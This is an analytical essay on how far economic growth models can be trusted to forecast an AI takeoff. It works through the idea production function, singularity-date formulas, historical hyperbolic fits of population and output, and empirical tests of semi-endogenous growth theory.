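# How far to trust growth-model forecasts of AI takeoff

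## What a growth-model forecast of AI takeoff consists of

A growth model is a set of equations that describe how output, technology, labour and capital change and affect one another. Economists built such models to explain facts like the steady rise of American income per person, about 2 percent a year over some 150 years (Jones, *Paul Romer*, 2019). Researchers now also use them to forecast AI takeoff, the period in which AI progress, or the growth it causes, speeds up far beyond its earlier pace. The models quantify a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

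Several papers from 2026 start from nearly the same equation and arrive at different answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) calculates that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulation runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) concludes that the loop of AI improving AI is probably too weak to sustain itself now, though it seems to be strengthening. A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) reaches infinity within six years. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the papers forecast different things. The rest comes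 from the numbers and assumptions they put into the equation.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays fixed. World output growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent a year it would double in a little over two and a half. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes growth of world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the modern rate, as the definition of explosive growth, and the term has that meaning here. (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use "explosive" for any growth faster than exponential.)

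Growth is super-exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that doublings get shorter. Whether the quantity reaches infinity by a finite date depends on how fast they shorten. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the quantity reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates it with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers speed up their own designers. If the doublings instead take two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, their sum has no limit, and the quantity keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity.

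| Type of growth | Successive doublings (years) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 20 years | 200 years |
| Super-exponential without a singularity | 2, 1, ⅔, ½ … | 5.9 years | 10.4 years |
| Hyperbolic | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

The two accelerating series begin with the same two doublings, so an observer in the third year could not tell them apart. Ord similarly warns that monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent fits a curve that never reaches a singularity.

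### Why ideas can make growth accelerate

A production function is a formula that gives the amount of output for any amounts of the inputs. Jones writes the version behind Romer's theory as Y = F(A, X), where Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and X is everything else, such as workers, machines and materials. The inputs in X are rival. A chemist, for example, cannot work in two laboratories at once. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. One of Romer's favourite examples was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar, salts and minerals that saves children with severe diarrhoea. Using the recipe to treat one child does not stop anyone from using it to treat another.

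Because knowledge is non-rival, a firm can double its output of an antibiotic by building a second, identical laboratory, without inventing the antibiotic again. Doubling X alone therefore doubles Y, so doubling both X and A more than doubles Y, as long as the extra knowledge is of any use. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Increasing returns produce acceleration only where output can itself expand the inputs. Davidson calls an input of this kind accumulable. Capital is the standard case, because people invest part of what the economy produces in new machines. Take an economy with capital K as its only input, output equal to K^α, and a fixed share s of output going into new capital:

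dK/dt = s K^α

The growth rate of capital is then s K^(α−1). With α = 0.5, every doubling of capital lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. With α = 1 the rate stays the same, and with α = 1.5 every doubling raises it by 41 percent. Capital on its own has an α well below 1, since extra machines add little when workers are already busy with the ones they have. For growth to accelerate, other inputs must accumulate too. On Davidson's account, population and technology both did so for most of history, because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 that link broke in the richest countries, where families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI systems.

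### The idea production function

The other formula that the forecasts need gives the speed at which technology improves. Economists call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate of change of A, the level of technology. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ accounts for the duplicated work that occurs when more people do research at the same time. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β), so with β = 1 every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve.

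Romer's 1990 version set λ to 1 and β to 0, so a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth. The data contradicted this, as Jones recounts, because research effort rose for decades while productivity growth did not. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones's work founded, therefore makes β positive, so steady progress requires ever more research effort.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If research labour grows at n percent a year, technology growth settles at the rate g where the gain from extra researchers, λn, exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, βg. Setting these equal gives g = rn, so each percent of growth in research labour produces r percent of growth in technology.

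The forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration with computing hardware held fixed, change one thing: AI supplies the labour. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power C, and A measures how efficiently their software uses it. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers that the same machines can run, so L = CA. Ord carries out the substitution:

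dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = δ C^λ

This is the capital equation with 1 + ε in place of α. Research labour now grows at the same rate as technology. If r is above 1, an extra percent of labour yields more than an extra percent of technology, which supplies more than an extra percent of labour, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the last, and growth slows.

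Authors define r differently. Here, as in Chan and colleagues, it stands for λ/β. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β. For the case in which AI labour can easily replace computing power in research, their condition is φ + λ > 1. All three conditions require λ to be larger than β, but the values of r differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 in the notation used here and 1.3 in Ord's.

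### The singularity date

When ε is positive, the equation reaches infinity at a date that takes only a few lines to derive. The growth rate of A is g = c A^ε. A rise of 1 percent in A raises g by ε percent, and A is rising at the rate g, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate εg:

dg/dt = ε g²

It follows that the inverse of the growth rate, 1/g, falls at the constant speed ε. Growth becomes infinite when 1/g hits zero, and the time this takes from today's growth rate is

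T = 1/(ε g)

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from the history of three subfields of AI, so ε = 0.39. They also assume that AI software starts out doubling its efficiency every 4.5 months. The initial growth rate is therefore 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 a month (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), and T is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months. The doubling time shrinks by 0.27 months each month. A reaches 2.5 times its starting level after 5 months, 10.5 times after 10 months, and about 380 times after 15 months, when it is doubling every two weeks.

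The 17 months are counted from the point when AI has taken over all AI research, not from the present. By coincidence, Chan and colleagues give the same figure for the time until progress is ten times faster. In their calculation, the first doubling takes a full 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By that method, the singularity would come after about 19 months. The formula gives an earlier date because its doubling time is already falling during the first doubling.

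The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1, on the ground that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and β at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. This does not refute the forecast, since anyone who imposed the cap would have to re-estimate β, but it does show how much the forecast depends on the exponent λ.

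Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects AI to become infinitely good, and reads the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point. Chan and colleagues agree that the equations break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. A hyperbola could still describe a long stretch of real progress before that happens, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a population that later runs out of room. But a forecaster can't tell from the equation when that stretch will end. AI software improves tenfold if the equation holds for 10 months and several hundredfold if it holds for 15.

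### Capability, research speed and GDP

A forecast of takeoff may concern the capability of AI systems, the speed of research, or GDP, and acceleration in one may not carry over to the others. Cunningham and colleagues model each link between them with its own production function. Human labour and AI capabilities improve algorithms, better algorithms and training compute produce more capable AI, and capable AI contributes to economic output. Any of these links can be weak. For example, AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve its own algorithms while the broader skills that matter to most of the economy lag behind.

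The tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues refers to research speed, while Davidson's 30 percent threshold refers to GDP. Even with AI systems far better than people, GDP might take a long time to cross that threshold because experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow it down. Capability is the hardest of the three to pin down. In the equation above, A measures efficiency, so Ord remarks that the model describes a "labour explosion" more than an explosion of intelligence. Tadepalli illustrates the same weakness by pointing out that if only the total quantity of research labour counts, enough first-year computer science students could outdo a researcher like Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and finds that an explosion requires both to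 improve fast enough.

A further difficulty is that the same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### The parts of a forecast

Every forecast of this kind has five parts, and the 17-month example contains all of them:

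- Data. These are records of how fast AI software has improved and of how much research went into it. For the second, the estimates behind λ and β rely on counts of published authors.
- A theory, here the semi-endogenous one, in which research effort drives progress and ideas get harder to find.
- An equation that gives the theory an exact form. The power law A^(1+ε) is one choice among several, and it fixes what happens at levels of technology that nobody has seen.
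- Parameters: λ, β and the starting growth rate.
- Constraints left out. Chan and colleagues set aside limits on computing power and data in this calculation. They also note that training a leading model can take three months or more, while in the example the doubling time drops below three months in the sixth month.

The forecast's reliability is in doubt because the evidence for these parts comes from conditions unlike those it describes. Chan and colleagues point out that the historical tests of such models involved growth of a few percent a year, whereas a quantity that doubles every 4.5 months grows more than sixfold in a year, even before any acceleration. Also, when r is close to 1, a small error in its estimate can change whether the equation yields an explosion or a slowdown.

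Errors can enter in two ways, which call for different remedies. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing which numbers to put into an equation. If ε were 0.2 instead of 0.39, the singularity in the example would move from 17 months to 32. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the equation itself is right. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019), an engineering paper on equations that describe change over time, makes the same distinction between inaccurate parameters and a wrong structure, where the equation lacks important terms or includes erroneous ones. In the example, adding a term for the minimum time needed to train a model could remove the singularity, whatever the values of λ and β.

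More data helps with uncertainty about an equation's parameters but may do little for uncertainty about whether the equation is right. *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy* (2023), a study of models of ion channels (proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes), explains that when the equation is wrong, further measurements can narrow the estimates of its parameters without making its predictions much more accurate. A narrow range of takeoff dates computed from a single equation is therefore no evidence that the equation is right.

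## Fitting curves to ten thousand years of growth

The longest-running evidence for accelerating growth comes from estimates of world population and output since about 10,000 BCE. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, points out that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took millennia. If a single hyperbolic equation describes the whole period, explosive growth this century would continue an old pattern, and the steady growth of the past 150 years would be the exception. Researchers have looked for such an equation since 1960, and several of their curves fit the past closely, but the best-known forecast among them has already failed.

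### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this equation to them:

dN/dt = a N^(1+B)

N is the number of people and a is a constant. The equation has the same form as the one for self-improving AI software, with B in place of ε. Crowding slows growth in most animal populations, but the three engineers reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment. Their best fit put B very close to 1, which means that doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate.

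The formula for the singularity date, T = 1/(Bg), shows where 2026 came from. On the fitted curve, population was growing at about 1.5 percent a year in 1960. With B equal to 1, the curve reaches infinity 1/0.015, or about 67, years later. The engineers gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really expect an infinite population.

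As of December 2026, the predicted day has passed without any such explosion. There were 8.06 billion people in 2023, against about 50 billion on the curve, and the growth rate of world population has halved since its peak of 2.1 percent in 1968. Yet the forecast looked good for decades after that peak. The population was 5.3 billion in 1990, against about 5 billion on the curve, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Its growth rate had fallen behind long before then. During the 1980s population grew by 1.8 percent a year, compared with about 2.4 percent under the equation. A population total reflects all earlier growth, so it can stay close to a curve for years after the process behind it has changed.

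Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve using newer population estimates that run to 2023. Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and somewhat faster than that until about 1700. A hyperbola like von Foerster's, which had seemed to fit two thousand years of growth, fits only the years from 1700 to 2000, with its singularity in 2030. Around 1700 the yearly increase in population quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Instead of a singularity, Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. This is also an extrapolation, and it already looks doubtful, because growth of 0.9 percent a year from 8.06 billion in 2023 would pass that peak within three years.

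### Kremer's theory and the five regions

Von Foerster and colleagues had an equation but no economic theory. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived nearly the same equation from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: better technology feeds more people and leaves them no richer. Output is A p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A p^(α−1). If population always adjusts until income is back at subsistence, then

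growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

When α is two thirds, each 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compares countries and finds that better premodern technology led to larger populations that were not much richer, as Malthus's theory implies.

Kremer's second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Because everyone can use an invention, technology then grows at the rate γp, where γ is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

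growth rate of p = γp / (1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation with B equal to 1. Kremer tested it on population estimates reaching back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, it came out between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the period and how the regression weighted the observations.

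Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer also compared regions. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
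|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set γ) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and a means of making fire. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the probability of such a match at 1 in 120 if technology were unrelated to initial population.

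Those odds compare the theory only with pure chance. Large regions may have had other advantages, and Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. The predicted densities also vary in accuracy, and the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The comparison is good evidence that more people meant more invention, but much weaker evidence for an exponent of 1, because a smaller effect of population would have produced the same ranking.

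### Roodman's model with chance built in

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted world output instead of population and treated history as partly random. Earlier authors drew a smooth curve and counted departures from it as errors. But a plague or a war alters the level from which all later growth starts, so its effects accumulate. In Roodman's model, the growth rate of output y at each moment is roughly

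s y^B + δ + a random shock

The first term is growth from reinvested output, and δ, which is negative, stands for depreciation. Running the fitted equation many times produces alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not by 5000 CE.

Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the reinvestment term by 46 percent. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. The estimated chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger.

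With B at 0.55, the singularity formula gives a date of 2047 only if world output was growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7 percent. The two rates differ because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy and gives no separate weight to recent growth. Using 3.7 percent in the formula moves the singularity to about 2069.

Roodman also tested the model more strictly than by inspecting its overall fit. For each of 14 dates, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier observations, simulated many paths forward to that date and checked where actual output fell among them. If the model were right, the 14 results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of paths simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile,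 even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low.

Both misses come from the shape of the curve. Increasing returns make growth rise smoothly, a little faster with each doubling of output, so a sudden jump like the Industrial Revolution falls outside the expected range. Afterwards the economy is much larger, so the equation predicts still faster growth, which did not happen. Davidson dates the start of the shortfall in world output to about 1960. Roodman concludes from the run of high results that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that the model is not flexible enough to fit such a large and sudden change.

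### Whether the ancient figures can bear the weight

In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel went further. He argued that most premodern figures are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up, and that the more trustworthy ones fit a single transition from slow to fast growth just as well as a hyperbola. Growth did rise between 1500 and 1900, but Davidson accepts that one gradual step could produce that rise. The choice of curve matters for forecasts because a hyperbola implies further acceleration and a completed transition doesn't.

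The ancient figures are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Scholars' estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman explains that this is partly because scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures. The output series adds little independent information before 1500. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies population by a subsistence income of $400 per person per year. For later dates, he fills the gaps between a few income estimates by assuming that income rose along with population.

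Changing one uncertain population estimate can turn an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these figures, average growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. Roodman puts the margin of error for the year 1 at 75 percent either way. If the true population in the year 1 was 75 percent higher, average growth fell from 0.043 percent a year to 0.024 percent.

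Roodman checked how errors in the estimates might affect the result. He lowered or raised the whole series, changing the oldest figures the most. B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the singularity between 2050 and 2043. These checks only cover errors that all run in the same direction, so they don't test what happens if a figure in the middle is wrong and its neighbours are right.

In reply to Garfinkel, Roodman pointed out that the essay mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output, which means B equal to 1. A singularity needs only a B above zero, so evidence against Kremer's exponent does not refute hyperbolic growth. This is mathematically correct, but a forecast for this century also depends on the size of B, because a lower B can delay the singularity beyond any period that matters for planning. At today's growth of about 3 percent, the formula puts the singularity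 33 years away if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55, and 333 years if B is 0.1.

Roodman also objected that judging which of two curves fits better requires stating how large and how closely related the errors should be. Kremer had checked the errors in this way, but the informal case for separate transitions included no such check. A one-off transition has no constant B to estimate, however, so the point about exponents does not rule one out. Roodman granted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be over.

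### Growth in separate modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already turned the idea of episodes into equations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of exponential modes, each growing at a constant rate until a faster one overtakes it. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry is bringing the doubling time down towards 6.3 years. The average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, in which output becomes infinite in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the modes, because they have about eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three.

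A model with separate growth modes can still predict explosive growth. Hanson assumes that the next mode will outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, and obtains a doubling time of one to three weeks, possibly starting within a century. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), shortens the doubling time to days. The forecast rests on three past jumps in growth rate, and the first compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human economy, which are different quantities. The model also has no mechanism for starting a new mode, so it predicts when the next one will begin by extrapolation alone.

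Growth in the years since is a small test of Hanson's model. His preferred version puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020. At the midpoint, the growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, or one doubling every 12.5 years. The doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Hanson's modes and Roodman's hyperbola therefore both overestimated growth, though they disagree about how growth accelerates. Both treat the faster growth after 1800 as a trend that was still speeding up.

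### The demographic transition

The most common explanation for the recent shortfall is that people began to have fewer children. In Kremer's simple model, extra output leads to extra people, who produce extra ideas. Around 1880, extra output stopped leading to extra people in the richest countries, and the rest of the world followed later. According to Roodman, women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Economists have offered several reasons for this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, including that higher wages mean parents give up more income to spend time raising children, and that parents put more into each child's education.

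This was a structural break for the growth models: the process that generates the data changed, so relations fitted to earlier data no longer held. Davidson uses the break to defend the models. On this view, the long-run models described the world correctly for as long as more output led to more people, and the theory itself implies that they would fail afterwards. AI that does research could then restore the feedback loop.

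The defence has support. Statisticians measure birth rates separately from output, so the evidence for the transition doesn't depend on the growth models. The timing is also about right. Income per person in the leading countries has lagged behind the models since about 1900, shortly after birth rates fell there, and world output has lagged since about 1960, around when births began to fall worldwide. Kremer had already included the effect in a general version of the model in 1993. In that version, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so people become richer, and once they are rich enough they have fewer children. However, Kremer was explaining a slowdown that was already visible, so this was not a successful prediction.

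The defence fits other parts of the record less well. It cannot explain why the model predicted too little growth for the Industrial Revolution, since in 1820 higher output still led to larger populations in most of the world. Lower birth rates alone also cannot explain the steady growth of the twentieth century. In Kremer's simple equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, whatever determines its size. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, so technical progress should have become more than three times as fast, but income per person in the leading economies kept growing at about 2 percent a year. To reconcile the model with these facts, Kremer adopted a suggestion from Jones and assumed that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The defence therefore requires two changes to the model, one to the link from output to population and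 one to the link from population to ideas. The research data that led Jones to semi-endogenous growth theory provide separate evidence for the second change.

Davidson's explanation therefore accounts for much of the slowdown after 1900, and it rests on facts that anyone can check. But we can't test the claim that AI would restore the old acceleration against any historical period. Roodman's exponent of 0.55 reflects how quickly extra output fed extra people and how many useful ideas those people had. We can't infer the corresponding figure for factories, chips and AI systems from the ancient record, and it could be higher or lower. The claim would be refuted, however, if AI took over most production and research and world growth stayed near 3 percent.

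Accepting the defence also means giving up the forecast dates. The medians of 2043 and 2047 come from running the loop forward from 2019 as if it had never broken. If it broke around 1880 in the leading countries and AI must restore it, acceleration begins only when AI can replace people across most of the economy. Forecasters cannot predict when that will happen from ten thousand years of output data.

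## How well growth theory has been tested

The takeoff forecasts get their central equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, which is based mostly on data from rich countries since about 1880. These data are far better than any estimate for 10,000 BCE. Economists have used them to reject several other theories of growth, but have had less success confirming semi-endogenous theory itself.

### Solow's unexplained remainder

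Modern growth theory starts with a 1956 model by the economist Robert Solow. Output depends on capital, labour and technology, and each extra machine adds less than the one before. A country that saves more therefore grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate. If capital's exponent is one third, a common estimate, doubling the share of output that goes into investment eventually raises income per person by 41 percent and leaves long-run growth unchanged. Only better technology can keep income per person rising, and its rate of improvement is exogenous, meaning that economists assume it rather than explain it within the model.

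In 1957 Solow found that additional capital accounted for only about an eighth of the doubling in US output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. He assigned the rest to "technical change", his term for everything that the measured inputs did not explain. The economist Moses Abramovitz called a remainder like this a measure of our ignorance. The remainder is now usually called total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined.

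Davidson looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assume technology will improve at a constant exponential rate. Projections that make this assumption are not evidence against a takeoff, because they take the pace of technological progress as given.

### Romer's prediction and Jones's test

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer modeled technical progress as the result of investment by profit-seeking firms. Because the model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman soon published models with the same property, as did Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt.

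Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared this prediction with the record. Extending the 1880–1929 trend in US income per person to 1987 would have overestimated the actual level by about 5 percent or less. Yet the number of US scientists and engineers in research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. By Romer's equation, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold. Instead, it showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

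The rejection holds up against the obvious objections. One country's growth may depend on research done elsewhere, but research grew in all four countries, and pooling them gives the same result. Growth rates are also noisy, but the upper end of Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the US trend is a rise of only 0.28 percentage points per decade, or about one point over four decades. A fivefold rise from 2 percent would have added eight percentage points.

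Jones also tested "AK" models, in which capital, broadly defined, has constant returns (α = 1 in the capital equation). These models imply that a permanently higher investment rate makes growth permanently faster, but in rich countries the boost faded within eight to ten years. Many AI forecasts rely on constant or increasing returns to accumulable inputs, so they can be right only if AI gives the economy a property it lacked in the twentieth century.

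### Two ways to repair the theory

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) kept Romer's framework but made β positive, so that steady progress requires a growing research workforce. That workforce cannot grow faster than the population forever. If the population stops growing, income per person eventually stops growing too.

Jones designed this model to fit the facts that had refuted its predecessor, so the fit is weak evidence for it. *Growth Without Scale Effects* and later models of the same family also fit those facts, but in a different way. In these models, growth depends on the number of researchers per product. A larger economy has more researchers but also develops more kinds of product, so the researchers are spread over more products and each product improves no faster than before.

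These theories' predictions match for the postwar decades but could differ sharply for AI. If AI caused a one-time thousandfold increase in the research workforce, growth under semi-endogenous theory would jump and then fade as ideas became harder to find. Under the product theory, growth would rise a thousandfold if the number of products stayed the same, but would not change if products multiplied in step with researchers. Postwar data can't show which would happen.

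In *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) found no scale effects in 19 rich countries but significant ones in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016. They argue that emerging economies are still approaching their long-run path, and that extra research raises growth until they reach it. This agrees with semi-endogenous theory, but the result is somewhat fragile. When they exclude China and India, they still report a scale effect, but the estimated effect of research labour on income growth drops from 0.045 to 0.014, which is less than its standard error. Emerging economies can also grow by adopting technology from abroad, which is not possible at the frontier.

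American growth looks steady, but the economy may not have settled on the long-run path that the formula g = rn describes. Jones (2002) points out that fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, compared with more than 80 percent in 1993, and that the share of workers in research tripled after 1950. In Solow's model and in semi-endogenous theory, such increases make people permanently richer but speed up growth only temporarily, and neither share can rise above 100 percent. If either theory is right, part of the 2 percent growth rate may be temporary.

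### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Jones's tests used national totals. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied individual industries, products and firms. They measured research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers, and found that it fell everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of their data as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

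The chip figures are compatible with a takeoff, although people often cite this result as evidence against one. Chip density grew at a continuous rate of roughly 35 percent a year and research effort at roughly 7 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second puts r near 5. This method is rough. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that for a chess program it gave almost three times the value of a full statistical fit. Still, chip ideas could be getting harder to find while r is well above 1. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of only about 0.32.

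Even an r of 0.32 would not rule out explosive growth if AI replaced workers throughout the economy. The threshold of 1 applies when research is the only feedback loop. If AI also did production, extra output would pay for more machines and AI workers as well as more research. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explains that doubling capital and labour already nearly doubles output. Ideas only have to push the total past a doubling, and an r of about 0.3 would be enough.

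The main objections to Bloom and colleagues concern their measurements. For the whole economy, they counted researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates. Erdil and colleagues object that a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and that this spending may not be what raises productivity. Bloom and colleagues also dropped many cases because they could not match the progress to the research behind it. Light, for example, became cheaper because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which came from separate fields.

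Output is no easier to measure, because nobody observes TFP directly. One estimate that Erdil and colleagues cite is that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004. Another, based on a higher assumed level of Chinese output in 1978, is near zero.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. A rise in income from $10,000 to $10,200 counts the same as one from $50,000 to $51,000, although the second is five times as large in dollars. If growth were measured in dollars, research productivity would show a much smaller decline, or none. The objection matters more for what "harder to find" means than for the forecasts, which are about percentage growth and so need a percentage measure.

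### Why the data cannot separate λ from β

Even with better measurements, the exponents λ and β can't be estimated separately when research and technology both grow at steady rates, because every pair with the same ratio fits equally well. US research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, and TFP by 1.41 percent. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 matches these rates, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.83.

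The actual series are almost this uninformative, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations provide about as much information about the separate exponents as three observations of unrelated series would. Their best-fit estimates are 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5.

This hardly matters for ordinary growth, because the long-run rate depends only on the ratio r. But the date of a singularity depends on the difference, ε = λ − β. Exponents of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give the same r as λ = 1.2 and β = 0.8, but the second pair has twice the ε, so the singularity comes in half the time from the same starting rate.

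Erdil and colleagues also could not reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on US productivity (λ = 0, p = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American growth must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons include the history of particular inventions and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. Two smooth upward trends would look much the same whether or not one caused the other, so this result is not evidence that research is useless. If λ is positive, the ratio is known fairly well, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

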